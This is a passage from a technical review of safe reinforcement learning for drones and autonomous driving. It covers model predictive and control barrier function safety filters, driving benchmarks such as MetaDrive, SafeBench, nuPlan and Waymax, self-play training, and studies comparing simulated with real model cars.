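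- Lap times or speeds come with success rates, since a controller can often trade one for the other.
- For MPC, the paper states the fallback, how often it took over, and the slowest computing times on the computer that will control the robot.

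## Safety filters on the benchmark and in flight

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It passes on safe commands and changes unsafe ones as little as possible, so the robot can stay within a limit even if the policy has no information about it. The learned safety layer that Yuan and colleagues combined with PPO is a filter of this kind, but it predicts only one step ahead. The two filters that researchers use most are designed to keep a robot within its limits indefinitely, which requires a model of the robot.

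### Filtering with a plan

A model predictive safety filter is a form of model predictive control (MPC) with an unusual objective. It ignores the task and minimises the change to the policy's command $\pi(x_k)$:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\ \lVert \pi(x_k)-u_0\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{X}_i\subseteq\mathbb{X}_c,\quad u_i\in\mathbb{U}_c,\quad \mathbb{X}_H\subseteq\mathbb{X}_{\text{term}}$$

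The set $\mathbb{X}_i$ contains every state the robot could be in after $i$ steps, provided the model's error stays within a known bound. The limits on states and commands are $\mathbb{X}_c$ and $\mathbb{U}_c$. The terminal set $\mathbb{X}_{\text{term}}$ is a region where a simple, known controller can keep the robot forever. At every control step:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The solver looks for a plan of $H$ commands that starts with the proposed one, stays within the limits and ends in the terminal set.
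3. If such a plan exists, the robot carries out the proposed command. If not, it carries out the nearest command that does allow such a plan.
4. The filter takes a new measurement and starts again.

If a plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step, consisting of the rest of the old plan followed by one step of the terminal controller.

Suppose a drone is at 1.70 metres and climbing at 2 metres per second towards a ceiling at 2 metres. Its policy commands an upward acceleration of 5 m/s², 50 times a second. After one such step, the drone could still cut its motors and stop at 1.97 metres, so the filter allows the command. After a second step, it could stop only at 2.03 metres, so the filter replaces the second command with a deceleration of about 1.7 m/s², the smallest change that still lets the drone stop in time. The motors then have to stay off until the drone stops climbing.

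### Limiting how fast safety can fall

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter solves a small quadratic program at each step:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\lVert u-\pi(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\gamma\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The condition allows $h$ to fall quickly far from the boundary, but not to fall at all on the boundary.

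For a one-dimensional example, suppose the command $u$ is the drone's climbing speed and the ceiling is again at 2 metres. With $h = 2 - z$, the rate of change is $\dot h = -u$, and the inequality becomes

$$u \le \gamma\,(2-z)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the drone may climb at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1.5 metres high, and at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 1.9 metres high. If the policy commands 0.8 metres per second at 1.5 metres, the filter lowers it to 0.5, but a command of 0.3 passes unchanged. The drone approaches the ceiling more and more slowly and never crosses it.

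This program is much quicker to solve than the one in a predictive filter, but the designer must first find a suitable $h$. That is difficult for a complicated robot because every state in the safe set must allow a command that satisfies the inequality. A predictive filter needs only a small terminal set and computes the rest in flight.

### Training with the filter switched on

Engineers often add a filter to a finished policy, which then has to fly a system it never trained on. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested three ways of including a predictive filter in PPO's training:

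- filtering every command during training
- subtracting $\alpha\lVert u_{\text{proposed}}-u_{\text{filtered}}\rVert^2$ from the reward, so that the policy learns to avoid corrections
- starting each trial only from states for which the filter can find a plan

They tried every combination of the three changes on a simulated three-dimensional quadrotor in safe-control-gym. The quadrotor had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with position limits 5% tighter than the path. Filtering the commands nearly eliminated violations during training, especially when combined with safe starts. Safe starts also made learning much faster. Using all three changes gave the highest return and the fewest violations.

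They then compared this combination with ordinary training, with and without a fixed penalty for each violation. The maximum return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 222 | 83% | 2.3 ms |
| Ordinary, penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67% | 2.8 ms |
| All three changes, $\alpha=1$ | 214 | 31 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
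| All three changes, $\alpha=10$ | 211 | 211 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

With the filter on, no finished policy violated a constraint. Return was only 2% higher than with the best penalty, well within the spread of the results. The large improvement was a reduction in violations during training, which would matter most if a real drone were learning.

The policy trained with $\alpha=1$ relied so heavily on the filter that its return collapsed when the filter was removed. Training with a larger $\alpha$ prevented the collapse, but every policy still violated constraints without the filter.

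Training with all three changes needed 2.5 times fewer simulated steps than ordinary training to reach a return of 200, but each step took about five times as long, so it used roughly twice the computing time in this simulator. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried two standard safe reinforcement learning (RL) methods, the learned safety layer and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). Neither converged, probably because the tasks have many dimensions and make safety hard to ensure.

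For the hardware test, the researchers trained new policies in a simulator that included the Crazyflie's onboard software, with domain randomisation and added noise. They then ran each policy five times on a real Crazyflie 2.0 with the filter on. The drone had to complete a horizontal figure of eight twice in 15 seconds while staying within 0.95 metres of the centre along each axis. The maximum return was 375.

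| Training | Return in flight | Variation in commands | Simulated training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 264 | 237 | 48% |
| Ordinary, penalty of 1 | 312 | 144 | 14% |
| All three changes, $\alpha=1$ | 316 | 200 | 6% |
| All three changes, $\alpha=10$ | 306 | 154 | 3% |

Training with the filter improved the return by 20% over ordinary training without a penalty, but had almost no advantage over training with the simple penalty. Compared with the filter-trained policy, the policy with $\alpha=1$ scored slightly higher but varied its commands 39% more, and the policy with $\alpha=10$ did slightly worse on both measures. The violations in the table come from training in simulation. The paper gives no count of violations in flight, so the hardware results are evidence about tracking and smoothness more than about safety.

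### When the model error exceeds its bound

A predictive filter's guarantee holds only while the model's error stays within the assumed bound. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured that error by predicting each next state from the current one and comparing the prediction with what happened:

$$w_{\max}=\max_k \lVert x_{k+1}-\hat x_{k+1}\rVert$$

In safe-control-gym, with random states and commands, the largest error was 0.0205, compared with 0.1267 on the real drone. The error combines metres, metres per second and radians, so it isn't a distance. The two experiments also used different models, so the sixfold increase isn't purely due to the gap between simulation and hardware.

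Because the flight data contained many outliers, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the error bound at the mean error plus three standard deviations, or 0.0515. A larger bound would have made the filter more cautious. The chosen bound is only about 40% of the largest error they measured, so the proof of safety doesn't strictly cover the real drone.

An unexpectedly large error can also leave the solver with no plan that satisfies all the constraints. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore softened the limits on the state. A plan could cross a limit, but it incurred a penalty that grew with the size of the violation, so the solver could always find a plan. This improved the simulation results and made the flights possible, but the limits were no longer strictly enforced. They attribute the remaining 0.22% of violations in training to the softening.

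Two newer barrier filters estimate the error during operation. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), learns the robot's dynamics and adds a safety margin based on recent prediction errors. It uses a barrier condition for discrete time:

$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)+S$$

The margin $S$ is large enough to cover a chosen share of those errors. With it, a cart-pole stayed safe throughout learning in all 100 simulated experiments, and a quadrotor did in 98 of 100. Without it, the cart-pole stayed safe in 19 and the quadrotor in none, though the cart-pole's violations were small. Its average worst value of $h$ was −0.013, which for a cart at rest is about 2 centimetres past a 2.5-metre limit. Zhou and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

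*LBA-CBF* (2026) tested its safety filter in flight on a Crazyflie 2.1 drone. The filter compares 250,000 possible outside forces with the latest measurements. In these flights, it used the best fit to steer the drone around a cylindrical obstacle. It kept the drone safe with a swinging payload, whose pull keeps changing.

### Chattering

A safety filter can also cause its own guarantee to fail. When a policy keeps commanding the robot towards a limit, the filter may stop the robot, allow the next command because the robot is now safe, and then have to stop it again. This rapid switching is called chattering. Engineers usually measure model error on smoother flights, so the error during chattering may exceed the bound that the guarantee assumes.

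The objective of an ordinary predictive filter encourages this, because it counts only the change to the present command. In the ceiling example, it let the drone accelerate until only a hard correction could stop it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, added up the changes over the next $M$ steps instead:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} 0.85^{\,j}\,\lVert \pi(\hat x_j)-u_j\rVert^2$$

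The filter runs the policy on the model to estimate the policy's later commands, and then tends to make small corrections early. On safe-control-gym's cart-pole, this reduced abrupt changes in the commands by up to 73% on one measure. The one-step filter had chattered even with an almost perfect model, so model error is not the only cause of chattering.

They also tested it on a Crazyflie 2.0 whose controller tried to fly 1.5 metres to either side of the centre, twice as far as the limit allowed. Near the limit, the drone swung back and forth by 16.3 centimetres on average with the one-step filter and by 3.6 centimetres with $M=10$. But with the longer horizon, the filter changed 194 of 497 commands instead of 76, and each solution took about 60% longer in simulation. Because the measured model error was large, both filters kept the drone well short of its position limit.

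### A continuous guarantee in discrete time

The barrier inequality guarantees safety if the filter updates the command continuously, but a real filter holds each command until its next update. In the one-dimensional example, the remaining distance to the ceiling is multiplied by $1-\gamma\,\Delta t$ over each interval of $\Delta t$ seconds between updates. With $\gamma=1$ and 50 updates per second, that factor is 0.98 and the drone stays below the ceiling. With $\gamma=10$ and an update every 0.167 seconds, the factor is −0.67, so a drone 10 centimetres below the ceiling is almost 7 centimetres above it by the next update.

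Faster updates don't solve every problem. A real drone can't set its climbing speed directly, only its thrust and therefore its acceleration $a$. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, used an ellipse of safe heights $z$ and velocities $v$:

$$h = 1-1.31\,(z-1.125)^2-4v^2,\qquad \dot h=-2.62\,(z-1.125)\,v-8\,v\,a$$

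When the drone is at rest ($v=0$), the ellipse covers heights from about 0.25 to 2 metres, but the acceleration disappears from $\dot h$. Any thrust then satisfies the inequality, so the filter passes every command, even at the lowest permitted height. The command stays in effect until the next update, when the filter may need to make a large correction.

In simulation, a similar filter chattered and let the system leave the safe set even with 1,000 updates per second. On a real Crazyflie 2.1, with an update every 0.167 seconds, the controller reduced thrust by 5% of the drone's weight so that it sank towards the floor. The filter's corrections jumped between 14% below hover thrust and 37% above it, and the drone left the safe set.

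Brunke and colleagues then tested three remedies in flight. The first shifts control to a safe backup, here hover thrust, whenever the command has little influence on $h$. It greatly reduced the chattering and kept the drone inside the set. The second rotates the ellipse so that the drone doesn't settle where the filter is inactive, and this also kept the drone safe. The third replaces the ellipse with five straight boundaries, chosen so that thrust always affects $h$, though this gives up a large part of the safe set. The drone briefly crossed the new boundaries but stayed within the original ellipse.

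*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, by Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), extends the approach with several boundaries. It adds an upper limit on the time between updates, and if updates come faster than this, the robot provably stays safe between them too. They tested the method in simulation and on a real quadrotor, where it kept the filter active and the drone inside its safe set.

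### Policies that can choose only safe commands

Some methods from 2026 make safety part of the policy, so training can only produce policies that satisfy the constraints. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) first train a backup policy that brings the robot quickly and safely into a small region where a linear controller can hold it. They then train the task policy with a final layer that allows only commands from which the backup can still succeed. Because the layer is differentiable, the task policy can learn to work with it.

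The method was tested only in simulation, on a quadrotor flying a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above the permitted ceiling. The quadrotor stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test trials. When the safety layer was removed after training, no trial was safe. Adding the layer only after training kept every trial safe but made tracking more than 40% worse. The benefit of training with the safety mechanism was much larger than in the 2024 filter study. The proof assumes that the designer knows the quadrotor's dynamics exactly.

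*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses RL to learn the parameters of a predictive filter's optimisation problem, so the filter needs no explicit model. The paper reports tests only on benchmark tasks and leaves uncertain dynamics and physical robots to future work.

In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that doesn't need a safety filter in flight. The policy chooses among 81 conventional controllers that share one Lyapunov function, $V(z)=z^\top P z$, where $z$ contains the tracking errors. On the boundary of a certified set, none of the controllers lets $V$ increase. The policy can therefore switch between them in any order, even at random during training, without the errors leaving the set. Their earlier paper, *Learning over Forward-Invariant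 Policy Classes* (2026), gave each controller its own Lyapunov function, which doesn't guarantee safe switching because switching between individually stable controllers can make the errors grow.

Both papers used only simulation. In the later one, the learned policy had an average hover error of 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 for a single controller from the middle of the set. The guarantee assumes a perfect model and no delay, so Tsai and colleagues tested delays separately. With measurements 60 milliseconds late, the policy remained safe in every trial, while a policy choosing from controllers without a shared function was safe in only 2%. Those controllers also had a wider range of gains, which may explain some of their failures. At 100 milliseconds, no policy was safe.

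## Safety environments for autonomous driving

Driving benchmarks have to simulate traffic as well as the car being controlled, because the car must avoid other vehicles whose drivers make their own decisions. The policy typically observes the car's speed and heading, the lane and route ahead, and either the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles or the distances a laser scanner would measure. It controls steering and acceleration. The simulator reports safety violations, which can include collisions, leaving the road, running a red light and driving too close to the car in front.

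Benchmarks differ in how heavily they penalise traffic violations. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) compares CARLA, an open simulator of city streets, with nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of human driving. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan has no penalty for running red lights, but it penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so a policy can raise its score by driving through a red light.

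### MetaDrive: new roads for every test

A driving policy trained in one simulated town often fails in another. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng et al., 2021) introduced a simulator that generates an unlimited number of road maps, so that researchers can test policies on maps absent from training. The simulator assembles each map from seven kinds of block, including curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections, with random lane widths and curvatures. If a new block would overlap the existing road, the simulator tries another, and after too many failures it removes the previous block and continues from there.

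The policy receives 240 distance readings from a simulated laser with a range of 50 metres, the state of its own car, and the direction to checkpoints about 50 metres apart. It earns reward for moving forward and for speed, plus 10 points for reaching the destination. The Bullet engine, which safe-control-gym also uses, simulates the chassis and wheels.

For the safe-driving tasks, Li and colleagues scattered traffic cones, barriers and broken-down cars on the road. The trial continues after a crash, and each time step in contact with a vehicle, obstacle, pavement or building adds a cost of 1, regardless of the speed of the impact. A car that leans gently against a barrier for 20 steps therefore accumulates a cost of 20, compared with 1 for a car that clips another at 80 km/h for one step.

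Li and colleagues trained each RL method for 500,000 steps. Some versions subtracted the cost from the reward. Others learned how heavily to penalize cost, as TRPO-L does in Bullet-Safety-Gym, with a cost limit of 1 per trial. The table gives their test results.

| Method | Reward | Cost per trial | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, cost subtracted from reward | 327 | 3.38 | 80% |
| SAC, learned price | 324 | 1.90 | 71% |
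| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 197 | 3.33 | 21% |
| PPO, learned price | 270 | 1.82 | 48% |
| CPO | 194 | 1.71 | 21% |
| Imitation of recorded human driving | 102 | 1.00 | 1% |

All three methods with a cost limit exceeded it in the test, although Li and colleagues report that SAC with a learned penalty weight met the limit during training. The policy that imitated human driving had the lowest cost, probably because it rarely drove far.

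Another experiment suggests why the limits failed. When PPO trained on only a few maps, its cost was low on those maps and high on new ones, and training on more maps reduced the difference. A policy's safety can therefore overfit to the training roads, as its performance can. Li and colleagues also tested policies on scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. Training on more generated maps did not improve success on the recorded scenes, but replacing some of the generated scenes with recorded ones did. MetaDrive's generated scenes lack pedestrians and cyclists.

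### SafeBench: scenarios chosen because they cause crashes

Random traffic rarely produces a dangerous situation, so a test on it can take a very long time to reveal a weakness. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, create dangerous situations in CARLA on purpose. They use eight types of pre-crash scenario from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, such as an obstacle on a straight road or an unprotected left turn, with ten routes for each. Four algorithms generate the details:

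- Learning-to-collide uses RL to choose starting positions for other road users that lead to a crash.
- AdvSim alters the paths of surrounding vehicles.
- Carla Scenario Generator follows hand-written rules and searches a grid of settings.
- Adversarial Trajectory Optimization searches for dangerous paths within explicit constraints, since an unconstrained search can produce traffic that breaks road rules or physical laws.

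These algorithms produced 3,140 scenarios. Xu and colleagues ran four RL policies through them all and kept the 2,352 in which at least two policies crashed. The policies had trained in ordinary traffic and observed only four numbers: distance to the next waypoint, forward speed, turning speed, and a signal for a vehicle ahead. An overall score between 0 and 1 combines ten measures, including collisions, running red lights, and smoothness.

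| Policy | Ordinary traffic | Selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 |
| TD3 (a refined DDPG) | 0.830 | 0.518 |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 |
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 |

In the selected scenarios, SAC had a collision rate of 83%, TD3 78% and PPO 60%. PPO crashed least of these three but ran red lights most often, so the ranking depends on which violations matter.

The collision rates are poor estimates of how often these policies would crash in normal driving, because Xu and colleagues selected the scenarios for causing crashes, using the same four algorithms that they then evaluated. The comparison may also be unfair to SAC, because some of the generators need a policy to attack while they search, and Xu and colleagues used an SAC policy for this. PPO could be ahead partly because attacks designed for SAC work less well on it. The four-number observation also handicaps the policies,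 because it doesn't show a cyclist approaching from the side. Xu and colleagues also trained versions with camera or bird's-eye images.

### CommonRoad-RL and highway-env: lighter simulations

Some environments, such as highway-env, leave out realistic graphics and detailed physics. Highway-env offers ten types of scenario, including motorways, roundabouts and intersections, with cars as the only road users. CommonRoad, a more formal benchmark, specifies a road network, obstacles, a starting state and a goal region for each scenario, so different laboratories can reconstruct exactly the same planning problem. *CommonRoad-RL* (Wang, Krasowski and Althoff) connects more than 4,000 of these scenarios to standard RL algorithms.

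The experiments used 3,000 scenarios of 40 seconds each, converted from 16.5 hours of drone footage of German motorway traffic. In each scenario, the policy replaced one recorded car and had to reach that car's final state, while the other cars repeated their recorded motion.

CommonRoad-RL can also penalise a car for following too closely. A gap is safe if the car behind can stop in time even when its leader brakes as hard as possible. If both cars can brake at $b$ and the follower reacts after $\delta$ seconds, the simplest version of the rule for a follower at least as fast as its leader is

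$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\,\delta + \frac{v^2 - v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b}$$

With a braking deceleration of $b = 8$ m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, two cars travelling at 30 metres per second need a gap of 15 metres. If the leader is travelling at 20 metres per second and the follower at 30, they need about 46 metres. With a shorter gap, the follower may be unable to avoid a collision, like the drone that is below its ceiling but climbing too fast to stop.

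Wang and colleagues trained PPO with two rewards. The sparse one gave 50 points for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision, −20 for leaving the road and −10 for running out of time. The dense one added terms for progress, lane position and safe distance. The sparse reward led to far more successes and fewer collisions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to poorly tuned weights in the dense reward. The distance penalty may also be at fault. They print it as

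$$r = -\exp\left(c\,\frac{d_{\text{lead}}}{d_{\text{safe}}}\right)$$

whenever the gap $d_{\text{lead}}$ is too short, with $c = 5$. Taken literally, this costs 90 points per step at 90% of the safe gap but fewer than 2 at 10%, which would encourage tailgating. The printed formula probably lacks a minus sign, but if the code had the same error, it would help explain the collisions.

Across all settings, the policies reached their goals in 40% to 85% of scenarios. Policies driving a point mass did moderately better than those driving a car that has to steer, but a point mass can move sideways, so a real car might be unable to follow some of its paths.

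### Traffic that replays, reacts or attacks

Cars that replay recorded driving can't react when a policy drives differently from the human it replaces. Suppose a human driver joined a motorway at 20 metres per second, with another car 30 metres behind at the same speed. If a policy takes the human's place but drives at only 15 metres per second, the replayed car keeps going at 20 and hits the policy's car after 6 seconds, whereas the recorded driver would have braked.

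Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) for traffic that reacts. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^* = s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's preferred speed, $s_0$ the smallest acceptable gap, $T$ the preferred time gap, $a$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable rate of braking. With $v_0 = 20$ m/s, $s_0 = 2$ m, $T = 1$ s, $a = 1$ m/s² and $b = 2.25$ m/s², the car behind starts braking at 3.4 m/s² and settles about 21 metres behind the policy's car without a crash.

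An adversary would do the opposite. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it hits the policy's car after about 3.5 seconds. The policy drives identically in all three cases but crashes in two.

The type of simulated traffic also affects what a policy learns. Replayed traffic penalizes any departure from what the human driver did, even a harmless one. IDM cars always brake for a car in front, so a policy can learn to cut in and rely on others to make room. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Waymo's simulator of the same name, found that RL can overfit to simulated road users. The simulator starts from more than 100,000 recorded nine-second scenes. Its IDM cars follow the recorded paths and adjust only their speed, so they cannot swerve to avoid anyone.

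*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) measured how much the choice of traffic matters by running one planner through difficult nuPlan scenes for eight seconds and changing only the behaviour of the surrounding vehicles.

| Surrounding traffic | Collisions involving the tested car |
|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 1.53% |
| IDM | 2.33% |
| Learned, follows a fixed plan | 8.92% |
| Learned, updates as the scene changes | 1.45% |

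Traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) caused more collisions than recorded traffic, even though it reacts to other vehicles. An IDM car responds only to the vehicle directly ahead, so at a junction it stays in the centre of its lane and drives into the path of a car coming from the side. In the learned traffic that updates its plans, cars yield or steer around each other.

A person can also control the other vehicle. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) lets people drive in a simulator alongside a motion planner and saves the encounters as new CommonRoad scenarios. People react realistically, but an experimenter can't make them repeat a reaction for the next planner.

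### Where the uncertainty lies

For the small robots, the uncertain quantities were mostly physical: mass, motor strength, wind. Driving benchmarks often assume that the car itself is perfectly known. A common choice is the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one:

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta = v\,\kappa,\qquad \dot v = a$$

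The model's commands are the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$ of the path. It has four states, fewer than the two-dimensional quadrotor, and leaves out mass and tyre grip, so the simulated car turns as well on ice as on dry road. Waymax offers this model, and Peng and colleagues use it with an LQR that steers the car along the planner's path. MetaDrive is an exception because it simulates wheels and suspension and can vary their properties.

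The other road users are much harder to describe. Their positions and speeds may be visible, but not where they want to go or how patiently they drive. An engineer can protect a drone by assuming a largest possible gust. The corresponding assumption in traffic would be that any car may do anything it physically can. Two cars 1.8 metres wide, centred in neighbouring lanes of 3.5 metres, are only 1.7 metres apart. If one could drift sideways at 2 metres per second at any moment, it would reach the other in less than a second, so a controller required to rule out such a collision could never drive alongside another car. The safe-distance rule avoids this difficulty by considering only how hard the car ahead can brake, so its protection depends on other drivers behaving within that assumption.

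This also changes the task for MPC, because a ceiling is a fixed inequality, while a rule against collisions depends on where the other cars will be at each future step. The solver therefore has to predict the traffic. If that prediction is wrong, it can still plan a collision, even with a perfect model of its own car.

### Planners and learned policies on nuPlan

The nuPlan benchmark compares hand-written and learned planners on the same scenes. It scores them from 0 to 100 on a combination of progress, comfort, staying on the road and avoiding at-fault collisions. One of the strongest planners, PDM-Closed, generates several candidate paths along the lane, uses IDM to set the speed, simulates each candidate and follows the best one. This resembles MPC with random sampling, except that it uses a small set of sensible candidates.

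*MDG* (2025) lists Val14 test set scores of 92.8 with replayed traffic and 92.1 with reactive IDM traffic for PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner. Diffusion Planner, a neural network trained on recorded human driving, dropped from 89.9 to 82.8. On these figures, the hand-written planner was clearly better at dealing with reactive traffic. Peng and colleagues found the reverse on the difficult scenes when they replaced the IDM cars with their learned traffic.

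| Driver | Score with IDM traffic | Score with learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM as the planner | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Replay of the human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |

Recorded human driving (last row) scored only 68.8 among IDM cars, below PDM-Closed, but clearly scored best among learned cars. This suggests that IDM traffic penalises normal driving. The learned traffic may also be biased. It comes from a diffusion model with the same type of neural network as Diffusion Planner, while PDM-Closed uses IDM, so each planner did better in traffic that resembles its own design. On a random selection of scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead of Diffusion Planner in both kinds of traffic, scoring 90.6 against 88.5 in learned traffic.

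The two learned planners in the table were trained to imitate human drivers, without RL. Other benchmarks test a larger part of the driving system. Bench2Drive, for example, tests policies that drive from sensor data, so a low score can come from poor vision as well as poor decisions. Its traffic does not react to the car being tested.

### Self-play at large scale

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided choosing a traffic model for training by using the policy to drive every vehicle. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes self-play as a setup in which one shared policy controls each road user based on that road user's own observations. The other drivers therefore improve as the policy improves.

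Identical drivers would be too predictable, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each one different reward weights. The penalty for a collision is

$$-(\alpha + 0.1\,v)$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. Unlike MetaDrive's cost, this penalty grows with speed. Penalties for leaving the road or running a light vary too, so some drivers are careful and others jump lights. Each driver knows its own weights but not those of the others, and has to cope with whatever they do.

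The Gigaflow simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. PPO trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs. Most driving is uneventful and adds little to training, so the algorithm discarded up to 80% of the data and kept the steps that turned out better or worse than expected. Training used no human driving data. The policy was then tested on three benchmarks without further training.

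| Benchmark and measure | Gigaflow | Strongest earlier result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan Val14, score | 93.8 | 92.2 (Diffusion-ES) |
| CARLA Longest6, driving score | 92 | 83 (hand-designed expert) |
| Waymax, collision rate | 0.43% | 4.59% (imitation) |

An earlier RL policy had a collision rate of 6.5% on Waymax, so RL itself was not the problem. The recorded human drivers had a collision rate of 0.61%, partly because some scenes begin with overlapping vehicles and Waymax counts any overlap as a collision. On nuPlan, Gigaflow scored less than two points above the best planners, and IDM controlled the traffic. Peng and colleagues did not test Gigaflow with their learned traffic, which could change the ranking.

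Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 of the policy's collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. They blamed 56% on IDM cars, for example one that swerved into the policy's car, and 42% on scenes that started with a collision. They judged only five avoidable and the policy's fault. This is their assessment of their own policy, but if it is roughly right, these benchmarks can no longer measure much improvement in drivers this good.

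In a separate test, also in simulation, the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents. US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. The two figures aren't comparable, because every car in the simulation ran the same policy with its most careful settings, and nobody was distracted or misread the road.

Later work has found this success hard to reproduce. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a similar way on the map of a real city, but these scored below Gigaflow on both CARLA and Waymax. The researchers traced the difference to specific faults, including policies that exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Self-play teaches a traffic rule only if the reward includes it or if obeying it helps the driver.

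A policy that has driven only with copies of itself may also develop habits that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. It adds a reward for driving in ways that are likely under a model of human behaviour. Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move according to the same bicycle model as its cars, so a simulated pedestrian has to steer and can't step sideways. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together but gives each type its own way of moving, goals and rewards.

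## Checking driving simulations against real vehicles

The MetaDrive, SafeBench, CommonRoad-RL, nuPlan and Waymax results above all come from simulated cars. Some of these benchmarks use real road layouts and replay recorded traffic, but no physical car carried out the policy's commands. Sisask and colleagues trained self-play policies intended for driving in Tartu, Estonia, but have so far tested them only in simulators, where the policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Most of the evidence linking simulated scores to real vehicles comes from separate studies, many of which used model cars.

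A driving simulator can be wrong about three things. Its vehicle dynamics may differ from the real car's, for example because real steering lags behind the command. Its sensor images may be cleaner than a real camera's. Its other road users may behave differently from people. Driving a real car on an empty track can test the dynamics and the sensor images, but not the behavior of other road users.

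### Model cars on closed tracks

The Donkey Car is an open-source, one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car that steers by camera. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, built a simulated copy of the car, its camera and an 11-metre indoor track. They trained three published neural networks to steer by imitating a human driver, once on simulated images and once on real ones. The study therefore measures whether tests in the simulator and on the track lead to the same conclusion about a network design, not how well a simulator-trained policy drives a real car.

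Every network drove 50 laps without leaving its track. The steering commands in simulation and on the real car were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the road differed significantly. The real car turned more sharply and corrected itself more often, perhaps because of noisier images and the delay before its wheels responded. Someone who compared only the steering commands would have concluded that the results transferred. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a related problem within CARLA, where a network's errors on recorded data correlate poorly with how well it drives.

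Stocco and colleagues then disturbed the camera images with blur, fog, noise and similar effects, and ran one simulated lap and one real lap for each of 285 settings. They scored each lap by whether the car left the track, whether it got back, and how early it went wrong. The scores matched in 58% of settings. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. For safety, the most important figure is how often a network that passes in simulation fails on the real car. The real car left the track in 25 of the 86 settings in which the simulated car completed its lap without a fault.

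The simulations gave some warning of these failures. Stocco and colleagues estimated each network's uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of it and measuring how much its steering varied. Testing the real car in only the 42 settings with the highest variation would have caught 21 of the 25 failures. When images were altered specifically to mislead the networks, the error was in the opposite direction, and the real car never did worse than the simulated one.

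In *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026) located a one-tenth-scale car with motion-capture cameras instead of its own sensors to isolate vehicle dynamics. They tested three hand-designed steering rules on paths from two planning algorithms, in a cardboard corridor and a simulated copy of it. They ran each pairing of rule and planner five times in each setting, for a total of 60 runs.

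A rank correlation measures how closely the order of the six combinations in simulation matched their order on the real car, with 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.89 for distance from the path, but only 0.60 for time taken and −0.71 for distance driven relative to the planned distance. Differences in speed probably explain much of the mismatch. The simulated car followed its speed commands exactly, while the real one had no speed feedback and averaged 0.40 to 0.67 metres per second when commanded to drive at 0.35.

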